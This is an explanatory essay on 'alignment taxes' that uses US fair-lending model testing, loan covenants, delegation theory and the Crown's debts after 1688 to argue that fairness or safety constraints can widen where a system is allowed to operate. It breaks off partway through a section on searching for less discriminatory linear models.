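# When Safety and Fairness Constraints Widen What an AI System Is Allowed to Do

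## Alignment taxes and the rules on lending models

Developers often constrain an AI system for safety or fairness by training it to refuse some requests, withholding some data from it, or testing it before release and fixing the problems they find. These constraints usually lower performance or add time and expense, which AI safety researchers call an alignment tax. But a regulator, a customer or the developer's own management can also make a constraint a condition of agreeing to the system's use, and the constrained system may then be used for more tasks than an unconstrained one. Consumer lending in the United States is a good place to look for this effect, because lenders there have tested predictive models for discrimination for decades.

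Suppose a bank's data scientists have built a model that predicts which loan applicants will repay better than the current model does. The compliance department will not clear the new model until it passes the bank's fairness tests. During testing, the bank keeps turning down some people who would have repaid and lending to some who will default. These mistakes seem to result from the fairness rules, but passing the tests is also the only way the new model can be used on real applicants, and a good test record might allow it to be used on more of them. Does the constraint shrink or enlarge what the model can do for the bank?

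In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US financial institutions handle discrimination in their models. Interviewees at institutions subject to fair lending law all described a dedicated fair lending unit, and almost all believed that regulators expected them to test for discrimination. The models that most directly affect customers, such as those for approving and pricing loans, get the deepest review. But the compliance department's objections are often not final. One engineer described fair lending staff as legal advisers whose advice an executive may ignore if the business accepts the legal risk.

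### What an alignment tax measures

An aligned AI system is, roughly, one that does what its developers and users intend. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on the AI safety forum LessWrong, defines the tax as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. In the best case, alignment doesn't reduce performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. In the worst case, alignment destroys all performance, and developers must choose between an unaligned system and none. The entry credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with two responses to the cases in between, which are to get developers to accept the tax or to find methods that lower it.

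Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, split the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022):

- A **performance tax** is a loss of performance compared with an unaligned baseline. Researchers usually measure it as a drop in benchmark scores. Leike preferred to ask how much extra computation the aligned model needs to catch up. If it has to produce two answers and keep the better one every time, the tax is 100%.
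- A **development tax** is the effort and money that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computing costs and pay for human feedback. For InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, Leike's "pretty rough" guess was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's own development cost.
- A **time-to-deployment tax** is the calendar time between having a trained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. It was about nine months for GPT-3, and Leike thought that by 2022 a repeat would take three.

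The categories of alignment tax also fit the bank's case fairly well. A less accurate model is a performance tax, the fair lending unit's salaries are a development tax, and the weeks of review are a time-to-deployment tax.

None of the three accounts for permitted scope, which is the set of decisions, users and settings in which a system may operate. Suppose the bank's unconstrained model would earn $50 per application and the constrained one $48, a performance tax of 4%. Suppose also that the bank's risk committee would allow the unconstrained model only in a pilot covering 10,000 applications, but would allow the constrained one on all 200,000 that the bank receives in a year. The unconstrained model would then earn $500,000 and the constrained one $9.6 million. The 4% figure is still correct, but it doesn't reflect the 190,000 applications that only the constrained model may handle.

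Leike's time-to-deployment tax comes closest, since it concerns when a model is deployed. But Leike counts a delay as lost business when customers would have paid for the unaligned model in the meantime, which assumes the developer was free to sell it. The bank may not have that freedom. Leike also argues that companies in a competitive market cannot sustain large alignment taxes unless someone enforces alignment standards on all of them. In that argument, however, enforcement only makes the tax bearable by imposing it on every competitor, and does not let the aligned system do anything more.

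Later work uses "alignment tax" in the same sense. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, notes that researchers use the term informally for lost capability and measure it as a difference in benchmark scores. Young then defines it mathematically, treating safety and each capability as directions in the space of a model's internal activations. The safety direction is a vector of length one, and the tax rate is the squared length of its projection onto the space spanned by the capability directions. The rate is 0 when safety is perpendicular to every capability, and 1 when any gain in safety must change some capability too. This definition is more exact, but it still measures alignment's effect on the model. Permitted scope depends on people outside the model, so no measurement of activations could reveal it.

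### From an application to a loan offer

An underwriting model estimates the probability that a loan applicant will default. Its inputs typically come from the applicant's credit file and application form, and include missed payments, current debts, length of credit history, and income. Developers fit the model to past loans whose outcomes they know.

The lender then has to use the predicted probability of default to decide whether to lend and at what rate. Suppose the lender loses 60% of the amount lent whenever a borrower defaults. For an applicant with a 5% chance of default, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3% of the loan. If funding, administration and profit require another 6%, the lender has to charge about 9% for a one-year loan (ignoring the interest that defaulters fail to pay). If the lender will not charge anyone more than 12%, the expected loss can be at most 6%, which corresponds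 to a default probability of 10%. The lender refuses applicants above this cut-off and offers everyone below it a rate that rises with their predicted risk.

An error in the prediction can hurt an applicant in two ways. Someone with a true risk of 8% gets no loan if the model estimates 11%, and someone with a true risk of 3% gets an expensive loan if the model estimates 8%.

### Two numbers: AUC and the adverse impact ratio

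Analysts commonly report the accuracy of a lending model as its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Here are five past borrowers:

| Borrower | Predicted risk | Outcome |
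|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | defaulted |
| B | 20% | repaid |
| C | 12% | defaulted |
| D | 8% | repaid |
| E | 5% | repaid |

Two defaulters and three repayers make six defaulter-repayer pairs. Borrower A ranks above all three repayers. Borrower C ranks above D and E but below B. The model therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, and its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The curve in the measure's name plots the share of defaulters that the lender would refuse against the share of repayers that it would refuse, as the cut-off falls step by step from 100%. The area under this curve is also 5/6.

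AUC depends only on how the model ranks applicants by risk. If every predicted risk in the table were halved, the AUC would stay at 0.83, although the lender would then charge everyone too little. AUC also does not depend on where the lender sets the cut-off, so the same small gain in AUC can change many approvals at one lender and hardly any at another.

The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by another's, usually with the more favored group in the denominator. If a lender approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 450 of 1,000 Black applicants, the rates are 60% and 45% and the ratio is 0.75. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, trace both the ratio and the "80% rule", which treats a value below 0.8 as a warning sign, to employment discrimination cases.

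The ratio depends on both the model and the cut-off. If the same lender accepts somewhat riskier applicants, so that approval rates rise to 80% and 68%, the ratio becomes 0.85 with no change to the model. The ratio also doesn't account for real differences in credit records between the groups. For that reason, Kumar and colleagues explain, the higher courts expect a comparison of *qualified* applicants, so a plaintiff usually cannot base a lending case on raw approval rates.

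Federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask about an applicant's race, except for mortgages, so a lender testing its model for racial disparities usually has to estimate race. Many of the people Black and colleagues interviewed said the standard method is to infer it from surname and address.

### What the law forbade

Two federal statutes ban discrimination in lending. The Fair Housing Act covers housing, including mortgages. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all credit and matters more for the models discussed here. Congress passed it in 1974 to stop discrimination by sex and marital status, and in 1976 extended it to race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over responsibility for them in 2011 and recounts this history in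 *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

For decades regulators applied two doctrines under the Act. The first, **disparate treatment**, means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic. The *Policy Statement on Discrimination in Lending* (1994), which ten federal agencies adopted jointly, gives the example of a credit card with a limit of $750 for applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 for older applicants. In another example, a lender finds a damaging entry in a white couple's credit report, discusses it with them, learns that it is a mistake and makes the loan, but refuses a minority couple with a similar problem without discussing it. That unexplained difference is enough to establish disparate treatment, because the doctrine doesn't require proof of prejudice.

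**Disparate impact** concerns neutral rules. Regulators' standard illustration, in the FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, is a lender that makes no home loans below $60,000. The policy applies to everyone, but it shuts out more minority applicants because of their incomes or the house prices where they live. That alone does not break the law. A legal challenge goes through three steps:

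1. The challenger shows that a specific policy falls disproportionately on a protected group.
2. The lender may answer that the policy serves a legitimate business need. The need has to be real rather than speculative, and cost and profitability can count. This lender might show that small loans cost as much to process as large ones and lose money.
3. The challenger can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a practice that would serve the same need with a smaller disparity. A modest fee on small loans might do.

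The official commentary on Regulation B, which the CFPB quoted in *Lending Discrimination* (2012), combined the last two steps into one test. The practice had to meet a business need that the lender could not reasonably achieve "as well" by means with a less disparate impact. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, though lower federal courts had accepted since the 1980s that it does. A CFPB rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed the doctrine from Regulation B.

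The steps are easy to apply to the bank's new model. The disparity might be an adverse impact ratio of 0.75, and the business need is to predict default. The less discriminatory alternative might be a second model with a ratio of 0.84 and nearly the same AUC. The result then depends on how close the AUC must be, and regulators never supplied a number. Some firms that Black and colleagues heard about build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2% of the best. At others, modelers reject any alternative that performs even slightly worse.

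The two doctrines also conflict, or at least many lenders believe they do. Reducing a racial disparity requires looking at race, but many lenders keep racial data away from the people who build models to avoid disparate treatment, and some withhold the test results as well. One engineer said that after a bad result the modelers "would just be told to change the model", without learning what was wrong with it. Much of the bank's delay may come from this arrangement rather than from the fairness standard itself.

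### Three claims in one

The claim that a safety or fairness constraint's benefits make up for its drawbacks could mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

A fairness constraint may improve the model. For example, a fairness review might lead the bank to drop a variable that predicted default only in old data, and the revised model might do better on new applicants. Comparing the two models on the same people would show whether it does. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a forum essay, also describes this kind of improvement, in systems that become more capable because of their alignment.

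A constraint may make a model slightly worse or somewhat slower to build, but with a loss too small to matter, such as a fall in AUC from 0.720 to 0.719. So small a loss removes one reason to resist the constraint, but it isn't a reason to let the model do more.

A constraint can lead a gatekeeper, meaning anyone who can widen or narrow a model's permitted scope, to allow the model to do something the gatekeeper would otherwise have forbidden. This can happen even if the constraint did not improve the model or was expensive.

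In the broad sense, an alignment tax is negative when the constrained system is worth more to its user than the unconstrained one. This can happen because the constraint improves the system or because it allows the system to be used more widely, but never because of lower cost alone. A company's accounts do not show which of the two happened. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, another forum essay, defines an alignment tax by its net effect on the company's bottom line over the next 3 to 12 months. Under that definition, revenue from wider use and revenue from a better product both count in the constraint's favor.

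Permission is the hardest of the three to establish, because whoever grants it might have done so without the constraint. For example, lenders widely use traditional credit scores, and as of 2022 Kumar and colleagues knew of no successful disparate-impact challenge to them. They attribute this partly to regulators' generous reading of business necessity, and partly to lenders' credible argument that scoring extends more credit to minority applicants than other methods do. Both explanations could hold even if no one had constrained the scores to be fair.

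## Why a constraint can widen what a system is allowed to do

The claim that a constraint can win permission for wider use rests on four premises:

1. Permission, and not performance, limits how much people use the system.
2. The gatekeeper widens the permitted scope on seeing credible evidence that the system is trustworthy.
3. The constraint supplies that evidence.
4. The wider scope is worth more than the performance lost.

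All four conditions have to be true, and each can fail under ordinary circumstances. At the bank, the first is false if the risk committee is waiting for a more accurate model, since a fairness constraint that lowered accuracy would then delay approval further. The second is false if committee members get blamed for a discrimination lawsuit but get no credit for extra profitable loans, because they may keep the model in its pilot whatever the tests show. The third is false if two years of clean pilot results would have persuaded the committee anyway. The fourth is mostly a matter of arithmetic.

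### How much performance the bank can give up

The example in the previous section counted only the new model's earnings. But the bank's older model still handles the other applicants, which changes the calculation a good deal.

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications a year. Its committee lets the new model handle 40,000 of them, where it earns $120 per application, and the older model earns $80 per application on the rest. With a fairness constraint, the new model earns only $112 per application, but the committee lets it handle 70,000.

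| | New model | Older model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 40,000 × $120 = $4.80 million | 60,000 × $80 = $4.80 million | $9.60 million |
| Constrained | 70,000 × $112 = $7.84 million | 30,000 × $80 = $2.40 million | $10.24 million |

The constraint costs the bank $8 on each of the 40,000 applications that the new model would have handled anyway, for a total of $320,000. The bank earns $32 more on each of the 30,000 applications that move from the older model to the new one, for a total of $960,000, so it ends up $640,000 ahead.

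To find the break-even point, write *u* for the value per application of the unconstrained model, *v* for the constrained model and *b* for the older one. Write *s*₀ for the number of applications the new model may handle without the constraint, and *s*₁ for the number with it. The new model is worth only what it adds to the older model's earnings, which is *u* − *b* on each of *s*₀ applications or *v* − *b* on each of *s*₁. The two totals are equal when

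*s*₁(*v* − *b*) = *s*₀(*u* − *b*), or *v* = *b* + (*s*₀/*s*₁)(*u* − *b*).

With the bank's figures, *v* is 80 + (40,000/70,000) × 40, or $102.86. The constrained model can therefore lose $17.14 per application before the bank would do better without the constraint. As a share of *u* ($120), this loss is (1 − *b*/*u*)(1 − *s*₀/*s*₁), which here is 1/3 × 3/7 = 1/7, or about 14%.

Leaving out the older model amounts to setting *b* to zero. The tolerable loss then appears to be 3/7, or about 43%, and the break-even value $68.57. A bank that believed this figure could replace a model earning $80 with one earning $68.57 on 30,000 applications. It would then earn $7.2 million in total, $2.4 million less than with no constraint.

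The baseline can also be wrong about how many applications the unconstrained model would handle. After seeing the pilot's results, the committee might have let it handle 60,000 within the year. The unconstrained total would then be $10.4 million, the break-even value would rise to $114.29, and the constraint would lose money at $112. The result therefore depends on premise three. The calculation also assumes that the constrained model earns $112 on every application it handles. If the extra 30,000 applicants are harder to assess and it earns only $90 on each, the gain from them is $300,000, which doesn't cover the $320,000 loss on the other applications. The bank also has to pay for testing and staff out of any gain that remains.

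Whether to compare the constrained model with an unconstrained model run on all 100,000 applications, which would earn $12 million, depends on who is deciding. A bank deciding whether to accept the constraint doesn't have that option. A legislature deciding whether the gatekeeper should have the power to refuse could allow it, and by that comparison the $640,000 recovers only part of the earnings lost to a restriction that the law created. The legislature would also have to count the effects on applicants, which the bank's earnings don't include.

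### The English Crown's debts

Premises two and three depend on the odd idea that someone can end up with more options by giving some up. The best-known historical case is a government's promise to repay its debts.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) begins with what stops a ruler from keeping a lender's money. Often nothing stopped the early Stuart kings of England. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the year's interest but refused to return the principal, demanded a renewal, and then paid no interest for several years. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8% on its own authority, and lenders did not get their principal back until 1628.

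A ruler who expects to borrow again has some reason to repay. North and Weingast argue that this reason weakens in a war that threatens the regime's survival, because the ruler then cares much less about future loans and keeping the money becomes more attractive. Lenders know this in advance. A ruler could in principle earn trust through a long record of responsible behavior, but North and Weingast write that they have "very seldom" observed it.

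Under the settlement that followed the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth to lend. For each new long-term loan, Parliament set aside a specific new tax to pay the interest. When the government needed another large loan in 1694, it invited the subscribers to form the Bank of England, which handled the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent.

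Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697 and £54 million in 1720. The rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 6–8% by the end of that decade and 3% in the 1730s. Heavier borrowing normally pushes interest rates up, so North and Weingast infer from the fall that lenders saw much less risk. William III had less control over public money than James I, but he could finance a major war against France.

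Historians have disputed nearly every step of this argument. In *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt: Britain 1690-1790*, Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars. British rates moved together with Dutch ones, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

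Other critics doubt that the Revolution caused the eventual fall in rates. The political scientist Gary Cox, in *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, lists rival explanations, including lobbying by creditors, a stable majority party friendly to them, victory in war and better markets for reselling debt. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, adds that some improvements in access to credit came before 1688, and that returns on land hardly changed during the century's upheavals. Koyama thinks the settlement's real achievement was a durable coalition of elites who broadly agreed about religion, foreign policy and the Crown's powers. Murphy, in *Demanding 'credible commitment'*, accepts that commitment is a reasonable explanation for the long run, but shows that when the government's promises looked doubtful, supporters of the new finance used print and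 direct action to make the government keep them.

The critics weaken the evidence from interest rates more than the evidence from borrowing. The debt grew more than sixteenfold in nine years, and that growth still needs explaining even if rates fell slowly. War explains some of it, since the government needed far more money and raised new taxes to back its loans. The argument that a government can borrow more by binding itself still holds, but this case supports it less than its fame suggests. The case also shows that a borrower that binds itself may wait decades for better terms.

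Cox nevertheless defends 1688 as a watershed, and the defense is useful well outside English history. Cox writes the value of a government's promise as

E(V) = P × E(V_r) + (1 − P) × E(V_M).

Here P is the buyer's estimate of the probability that the government will be unable to revise the promise on its own. E(V_r) is what the buyer expects to get if the government can't revise it, and E(V_M) is what the buyer expects if it can. Suppose a promise is worth £100 in the first case and £40 in the second. A buyer who puts P at 0.5 will pay at most £70, and one who puts it at 0.9 will pay up to £94. The government's actual intentions affect the result only through the buyer's estimates.

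Cox adds that a commitment is only as strong as its weakest link. James I sold baronetcies, a hereditary title, for £1,095 each and promised to create only a fixed number. He then sold more, and the price fell to £220. James had not revoked the early buyers' titles, but he had made them worth much less. In Cox's account, Parliament had limited the Crown many times before 1688 but had always left gaps. The Revolution was different because it closed them all together. A bank that passes a fairness test before launch but may retrain its model the following month has left a similar gap, so a careful committee would give P a low value.

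### Covenants on company loans

Companies also bind themselves to lenders, and there are thousands of loans to compare instead of one revolution. Once a company has borrowed money, its shareholders can hurt the lenders by paying the cash out to themselves as dividends, taking on new debt that ranks ahead of the old, or switching to riskier projects whose losses fall mostly on the lenders. Lenders expect this and charge for it, so shareholders pay for misconduct they may never commit. This gives them a reason to rule it out, which they do with covenants, clauses in the loan contract that forbid some actions and require others.

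The classic account, *On financial contracting* (Smith and Warner, 1979), found that debt contracts do not contain extensive direct controls on what a company produces or invests in, because such controls would be expensive. The contracts instead limit dividends and further borrowing, and leave shareholders with an incentive to invest well. The usual constraint is therefore fairly cheap and changes incentives without taking over the company's main decisions.

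Bradley and Roberts (2015), in *The Structure and Pricing of Corporate Debt Covenants*, tested the theory on 12,425 loans to 3,012 companies between 1993 and 2001. In a simple comparison, loans with covenants had higher interest rates, but riskier companies are also the ones that accept covenants. After Bradley and Roberts controlled for risk, and for the fact that the two sides settle the rate and the covenants together, loans with covenants had lower rates. Similarly, if the most worrying AI systems carry the most constraints, a raw comparison will make constraints look useless or harmful even where they help.

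Fast-growing companies in the sample were more likely to accept limits on what they did with the borrowed money, but less likely to accept limits on raising more later, which they expected to need to do. *Estimating the Benefits of Contractual Completeness* (Matvos, 2013) used the prices and choices of covenants to estimate their value to the companies that sign them. The estimated gains were larger than the spread on the loan, the margin companies pay over a benchmark interest rate.

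Most of this evidence concerns the price of a loan, but what a system is allowed to do is more like the loan's size. The model in *Do Banks Compete on Non-Price Terms?* is a closer parallel, although its effects are assumed rather than measured. In it, covenants allow lending on a larger scale but also block some actions that would have benefited the borrower.

The bank's arithmetic also left out the risk of depending on someone else's permission. When a company breaches a financial covenant, control passes to the lender. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Estimating the Cost of Control Rights in the Corporate Loan Market* (2022) notes that this creates room for renegotiation and transfers of wealth, mainly at the lender's discretion. A bank that has built its business around a committee's or a regulator's permission is exposed in the same way. The committee or regulator can ask for more next year, when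 going back to 40,000 applications would be painful.

### Delegation within limits

Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* began a line of work in economics on when to let someone else decide. A principal has the authority to decide, and an agent has the relevant information but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot pay the agent to do what the principal wants, and can only choose which decisions to permit.

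*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) restates Holmström's main example, which translates easily into lending. Suppose the right size for a loan is anywhere between $0 and $100,000, with every amount equally likely. Head office wants to lend the right amount but doesn't know what it is. The branch manager knows the right amount for each customer but always wants to lend $30,000 more. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the actual loan and the amount that side wants.

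If head office lets the manager choose freely, every loan is $30,000 too large. If it decides itself, the best it can do is lend everyone $50,000, which gives a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of about $28,900. That error is slightly smaller, so head office would rather give everyone the same loan than let the manager choose.

With a cap, head office can do better than either. The best cap equals the average right amount among the customers for whom the cap binds. A $70,000 cap binds whenever the right amount is above $40,000, and the average of amounts between $40,000 and $100,000 is $70,000. Head office's typical error falls to about $23,200. The manager gains too, since the typical error measured against what the manager wants is about $41,600 when head office decides and $26,800 under the cap. Without the cap, the manager would have had no discretion, so here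 the limit widens what the manager may do.

The cap falls as the manager's bias grows. A manager whose preferred amount is $10,000 too high gets a cap of $90,000, and one whose preferred amount is too high by $50,000 or more gets no choice. An AI developer can therefore win discretion either by bringing the system's aims closer to the gatekeeper's or by accepting a limit on what the system can do.

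Having more information, however, does not reliably lead to more discretion. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) analyzes a principal who chooses between delegating a decision and taking control. Delegating to a more aligned agent never leaves the principal worse off, but delegating to a better-informed one sometimes does, because a misaligned agent can use the extra information against the principal's wishes. This gives some support to premise one, since people may not use a system more widely just because it is more capable.

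The smooth relationship between bias and discretion depends partly on Holmström's assumptions. When Anesi and Seidmann replaced the continuous range of situations with a finite number, a small reduction in bias usually did not increase the number of permitted decisions, which changed only at certain critical levels of bias. A gatekeeper with a few fixed categories, such as pilot and full release, may behave the same way, so a developer could improve a system's alignment considerably without gaining any scope for it.

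The bigger difficulty is that these principal-agent models assume that the principal knows the agent's bias. The bank's committee doesn't know how unfair the AI model is, and has to work it out from evidence that comes mostly from the model's developers.

### If a constraint pays, why force anyone to accept it?

Environmental economists had this argument in the 1990s. *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) argued that properly crafted environmental standards can trigger innovation whose savings offset some or all of the cost of complying. This claim, now known as the Porter hypothesis, concerns better products and processes rather than permission, but the standard objection to it also applies to the claim that a constraint can widen what a system is allowed to do.

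Porter and van der Linde themselves raised the objection that if cutting pollution saved money, companies would do it without a law. They answered that this assumes companies have already found every saving, a picture they said had become obsolete. The objection rests on the same reasoning that leads economists not to expect a $10 bill on the ground, because someone would already have picked it up. If a company already picks the best of ten options, it can't do better after a regulator removes three of them.

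Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied that offsets exist but are special cases, and are very small compared with the cost of controlling pollution. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they put US spending on pollution control in 1992 at $102 billion and estimated offsets at less than $2 billion. This is strong evidence against the idea that regulation usually pays for itself, though not against the claim that it sometimes does.

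The mathematical version of the objection does not defeat the permission argument. Removing a company's options cannot help it if everyone else behaves as before, but the purpose of a covenant is to make lenders behave differently. The practical version is harder to answer. A bank that can gain $640,000 by accepting a fairness constraint should accept it unprompted, just as companies agree to covenants with no law requiring them to. Forcing the bank to accept it needs some further justification, and there are three plausible ones.

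One reason for enforcement is that the gatekeeper can't verify a voluntary promise. Every bank can announce that it tests its models carefully. If the committee or regulator can't tell which banks do, it will treat them all with the same suspicion, and the careful bank will gain nothing from its testing. Audits and penalties make the promise credible, much as Parliament's control did for the Crown's promises. But this only justifies offering enforcement, not requiring it. Banks that wanted wider permission could opt in, and the rest could stay in their pilots. Enforcement also doesn't help if the auditor can't see what matters.

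A common standard may be worth more than any one bank's effort. A gatekeeper can't study a different fairness test from every lender, and one lender's scandal may make it suspicious of all the others. Each bank would like a trusted standard to exist but would prefer that competitors pay for it, so nobody builds it. A mandatory standard solves that problem, but it also makes a bank with little to gain from wider scope pay for the benefit of others, and it gives large, established lenders a reason to write the standard around tests they already pass.

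Finally, a bank's managers may look only a short way ahead. Suppose the committee wants two years of results from the constrained model before it widens the scope from 40,000 to 70,000. The bank loses $320,000 in each of those years, then gains $640,000 a year. It breaks even only at the end of the third year, so a manager whose bonus depends on the first two years will turn the constraint down. A rule could correct this if the regulator knows the future payoff better than the bank does, but often it won't. The four decades of high British interest rates after 1688 suggest that impatient managers are sometimes right to doubt that the reward will come soon.

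### Lower risk or only the look of it

Premise two requires evidence that the gatekeeper finds credible. It doesn't require the evidence to be correct.

Suppose a regulator requires a fairness test of 100 lenders, 50 with trustworthy models and 50 with untrustworthy ones. If 45 of the trustworthy models pass and only 15 of the others do, then 45 of the 60 passing models are trustworthy, so a pass justifiably raises the regulator's confidence in a model from 50% to 75%. If the test were easier and 45 models in each group passed, a pass would be no evidence of trustworthiness, because half the passing models would still be untrustworthy. But a regulator that can't tell the easy test from the hard one will allow all 90 passing models to do more.

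A bank can cheat in this way without saying anything false. It could test its model at a generous approval cut-off, report an adverse impact ratio of 0.85, and then lend at a stricter cut-off where the ratio is 0.75. Conversely, a change in training that makes a model fairer may win no permission, because the committee can't see it. To find out whether a constraint lowers risk, someone has to compare the model with and without it on the same applicants, at the cut-off the bank will use. This comparison measures only the risk per decision, so total harm can still rise as the model makes more decisions.

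Loan contracts show how common the problem is even among professionals with money at stake. *Weak Credit Covenants* examined 1,240 credit agreements in the market for leveraged loans, which go mostly to companies already heavily in debt. Covenants that forbid certain actions were widespread, and clauses that weaken them were just as common. Loans with weak covenants carried slightly higher interest rates, so lenders were at least partly aware of the weakness. *Debt covenants, bankruptcy risk, and the cost of debt* found that four of the 24 most common bond restrictions were associated with significantly higher bankruptcy risk, partly because of faulty contract design.

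Permission that rests on appearances can also disappear quickly. In 2017 the clothing retailer J.Crew used weakening clauses of this sort when it restructured its debts. Loan prices reacted across the market, and the measures of contractual weakness in *Weak Credit Covenants* explain the pattern. Lenders had apparently not understood how little some of their covenants protected them until J.Crew used the gaps.

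## What fairness constraints cost in predictive accuracy

The bank's loss of $8 per application was invented, but the fourth premise depends on how large such losses really are. Mathematics can establish the direction of the effect but not its size.

Suppose a bank chooses from a set of possible models *F* and scores each model *f* by a measure of performance *A*(*f*), such as AUC. A fairness constraint rules out some of these models and leaves a smaller set *C*. Then

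max *A*(*f*) over *C* ≤ max *A*(*f*) over *F*,

because every model in *C* is also in *F*. The two sides are equal only when one of the best models in *F* already satisfies the constraint.

This result assumes that both searches use the same objective and the same data. A bank may choose its model by AUC on past borrowers when it wants profit from future ones, and the constrained model could be more profitable. The result also compares the best possible models, which lenders rarely have.

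### Why the measured cost can be close to zero

Suppose the best possible model has an AUC of 0.730, the best one that satisfies the constraint has 0.727, and the bank's current model has 0.722. The constraint lowers the best achievable AUC by 0.003. But if the bank responds to the constraint by searching hard and finds the best constrained model, its AUC rises by 0.005. This gain comes from the search, though it can look like an effect of the constraint. An equally hard search without the constraint would have raised the AUC by 0.008. To measure how a constraint affects accuracy, a researcher has to search equally hard with and without it.

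Many models are also nearly tied for best, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Two models can make the same number of mistakes but make them about different people. Suppose 500 white and 500 Black people apply for loans, and 400 in each group would repay:

| | Repayers refused | Defaulters approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, white applicants | 20 | 10 | 78% |
| Model 1, Black applicants | 60 | 10 | 70% |
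| Model 2, white applicants | 40 | 10 | 74% |
| Model 2, Black applicants | 40 | 10 | 74% |

Both models refuse 80 applicants who would have repaid and approve 20 who would default, so both are right about 90% of applicants. The adverse impact ratio is 0.90 for Model 1 and 1 for Model 2. A bank that compares the two only on accuracy has no reason to prefer Model 2. Model 2 also refuses 20 more white applicants who would have repaid, so switching to it would still hurt some people.

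In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that an equally accurate and less discriminatory model almost always exists. A given number of errors can be spread over a population in many ways, and a lender would have to be lucky to have chosen the one with the smallest disparity. They count two models as equally accurate if their accuracy differs by less than a threshold suited to the context, so the strength of their claim depends on that threshold. They also accept that the available improvement may be small. A model that makes few errors has few to redistribute, and developers can't know in advance which changes will reduce the disparity most.

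Sampling error can also hide a loss of accuracy. If a model misjudges 20% of 2,000 test borrowers, the standard error of that figure is about 0.9 percentage points, so a second model that misjudges 20.5% of another sample of that size may be no worse. But a loss too small to detect in a test can matter to a large lender, because half a percentage point means 5,000 more wrong decisions in every million.

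### How a lender searches for a fairer model

The traditional search removes one variable at a time. The lender works out which variables contribute most to the disparity, retrains the model without one of them, and checks whether the disparity has fallen and the accuracy has held up. If not, the lender puts the variable back.

Dropping the variables that seem to drive a disparity seems to work badly on machine learning models. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), four technology companies proposed less discriminatory versions of several underwriting models. Dropping these variables did not make the models significantly fairer, and it often made their predictions much worse. This is probably because credit variables overlap, so the remaining ones still contain much of the information the lender tried to remove. Automated searches for fairer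 models did better, and their improvements held for a new set of applicants with a different makeup. No single tool was best for every model and every measure of disparity.

An automated search usually goes something like this:

1. Train a baseline model in the ordinary way, and measure its accuracy and disparity on people whose records it did not train on.
2. Train a large number of candidates with different combinations of variables and different settings, such as the number and depth of decision trees.
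3. Discard the candidates whose accuracy falls too far below the baseline's.
4. Rank the rest by disparity, and check that the fairest one doesn't create a new disparity for some other group.
5. Test the winner on fresh data, because the best of a thousand candidates on one sample is partly the luckiest.

Another approach builds fairness into training. The software minimizes a weighted sum of prediction error and disparity, and a lender can change the weight to produce models ranging from the most accurate to the least disparate. This requires an estimate of each applicant's race during training. The five-step search suits lenders that keep racial data away from their modelers, because a compliance team can do the ranking.

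*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing different families of models before adjusting the settings within any one family. This takes fewer resources, so it suits organizations that have few. Most of the researchers work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organization. The paper also reports that in their earlier work on mortgages, a training method called distribution matching reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13%, and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, without reducing accuracy.

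### Checking every linear model

A failed search for a fairer model doesn't prove that none exists, since a better search might find one. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that can find a fairer model or show that none exists, at least among linear models. A linear model multiplies each of an applicant's characteristics by a weight, adds the results, and approves the applicant if the total is high enough.

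Write FNR for the share of repayers that a model refuses and FPR for the share of defaulters that it approves. If *f*₀ is the lender's baseline model, the method looks for the model *f* that minimizes the gap in FNR between two groups, subject to

FNR(*f*) ≤ FNR(*f*₀) and FPR(*f*) ≤ FPR(*f*₀).

This is stricter than asking for equal accuracy. A model that approved ten more repayers and ten more defaulters would be just as accurate, but the lender would lose money on those loans, because a default usually costs more than a good loan earns.

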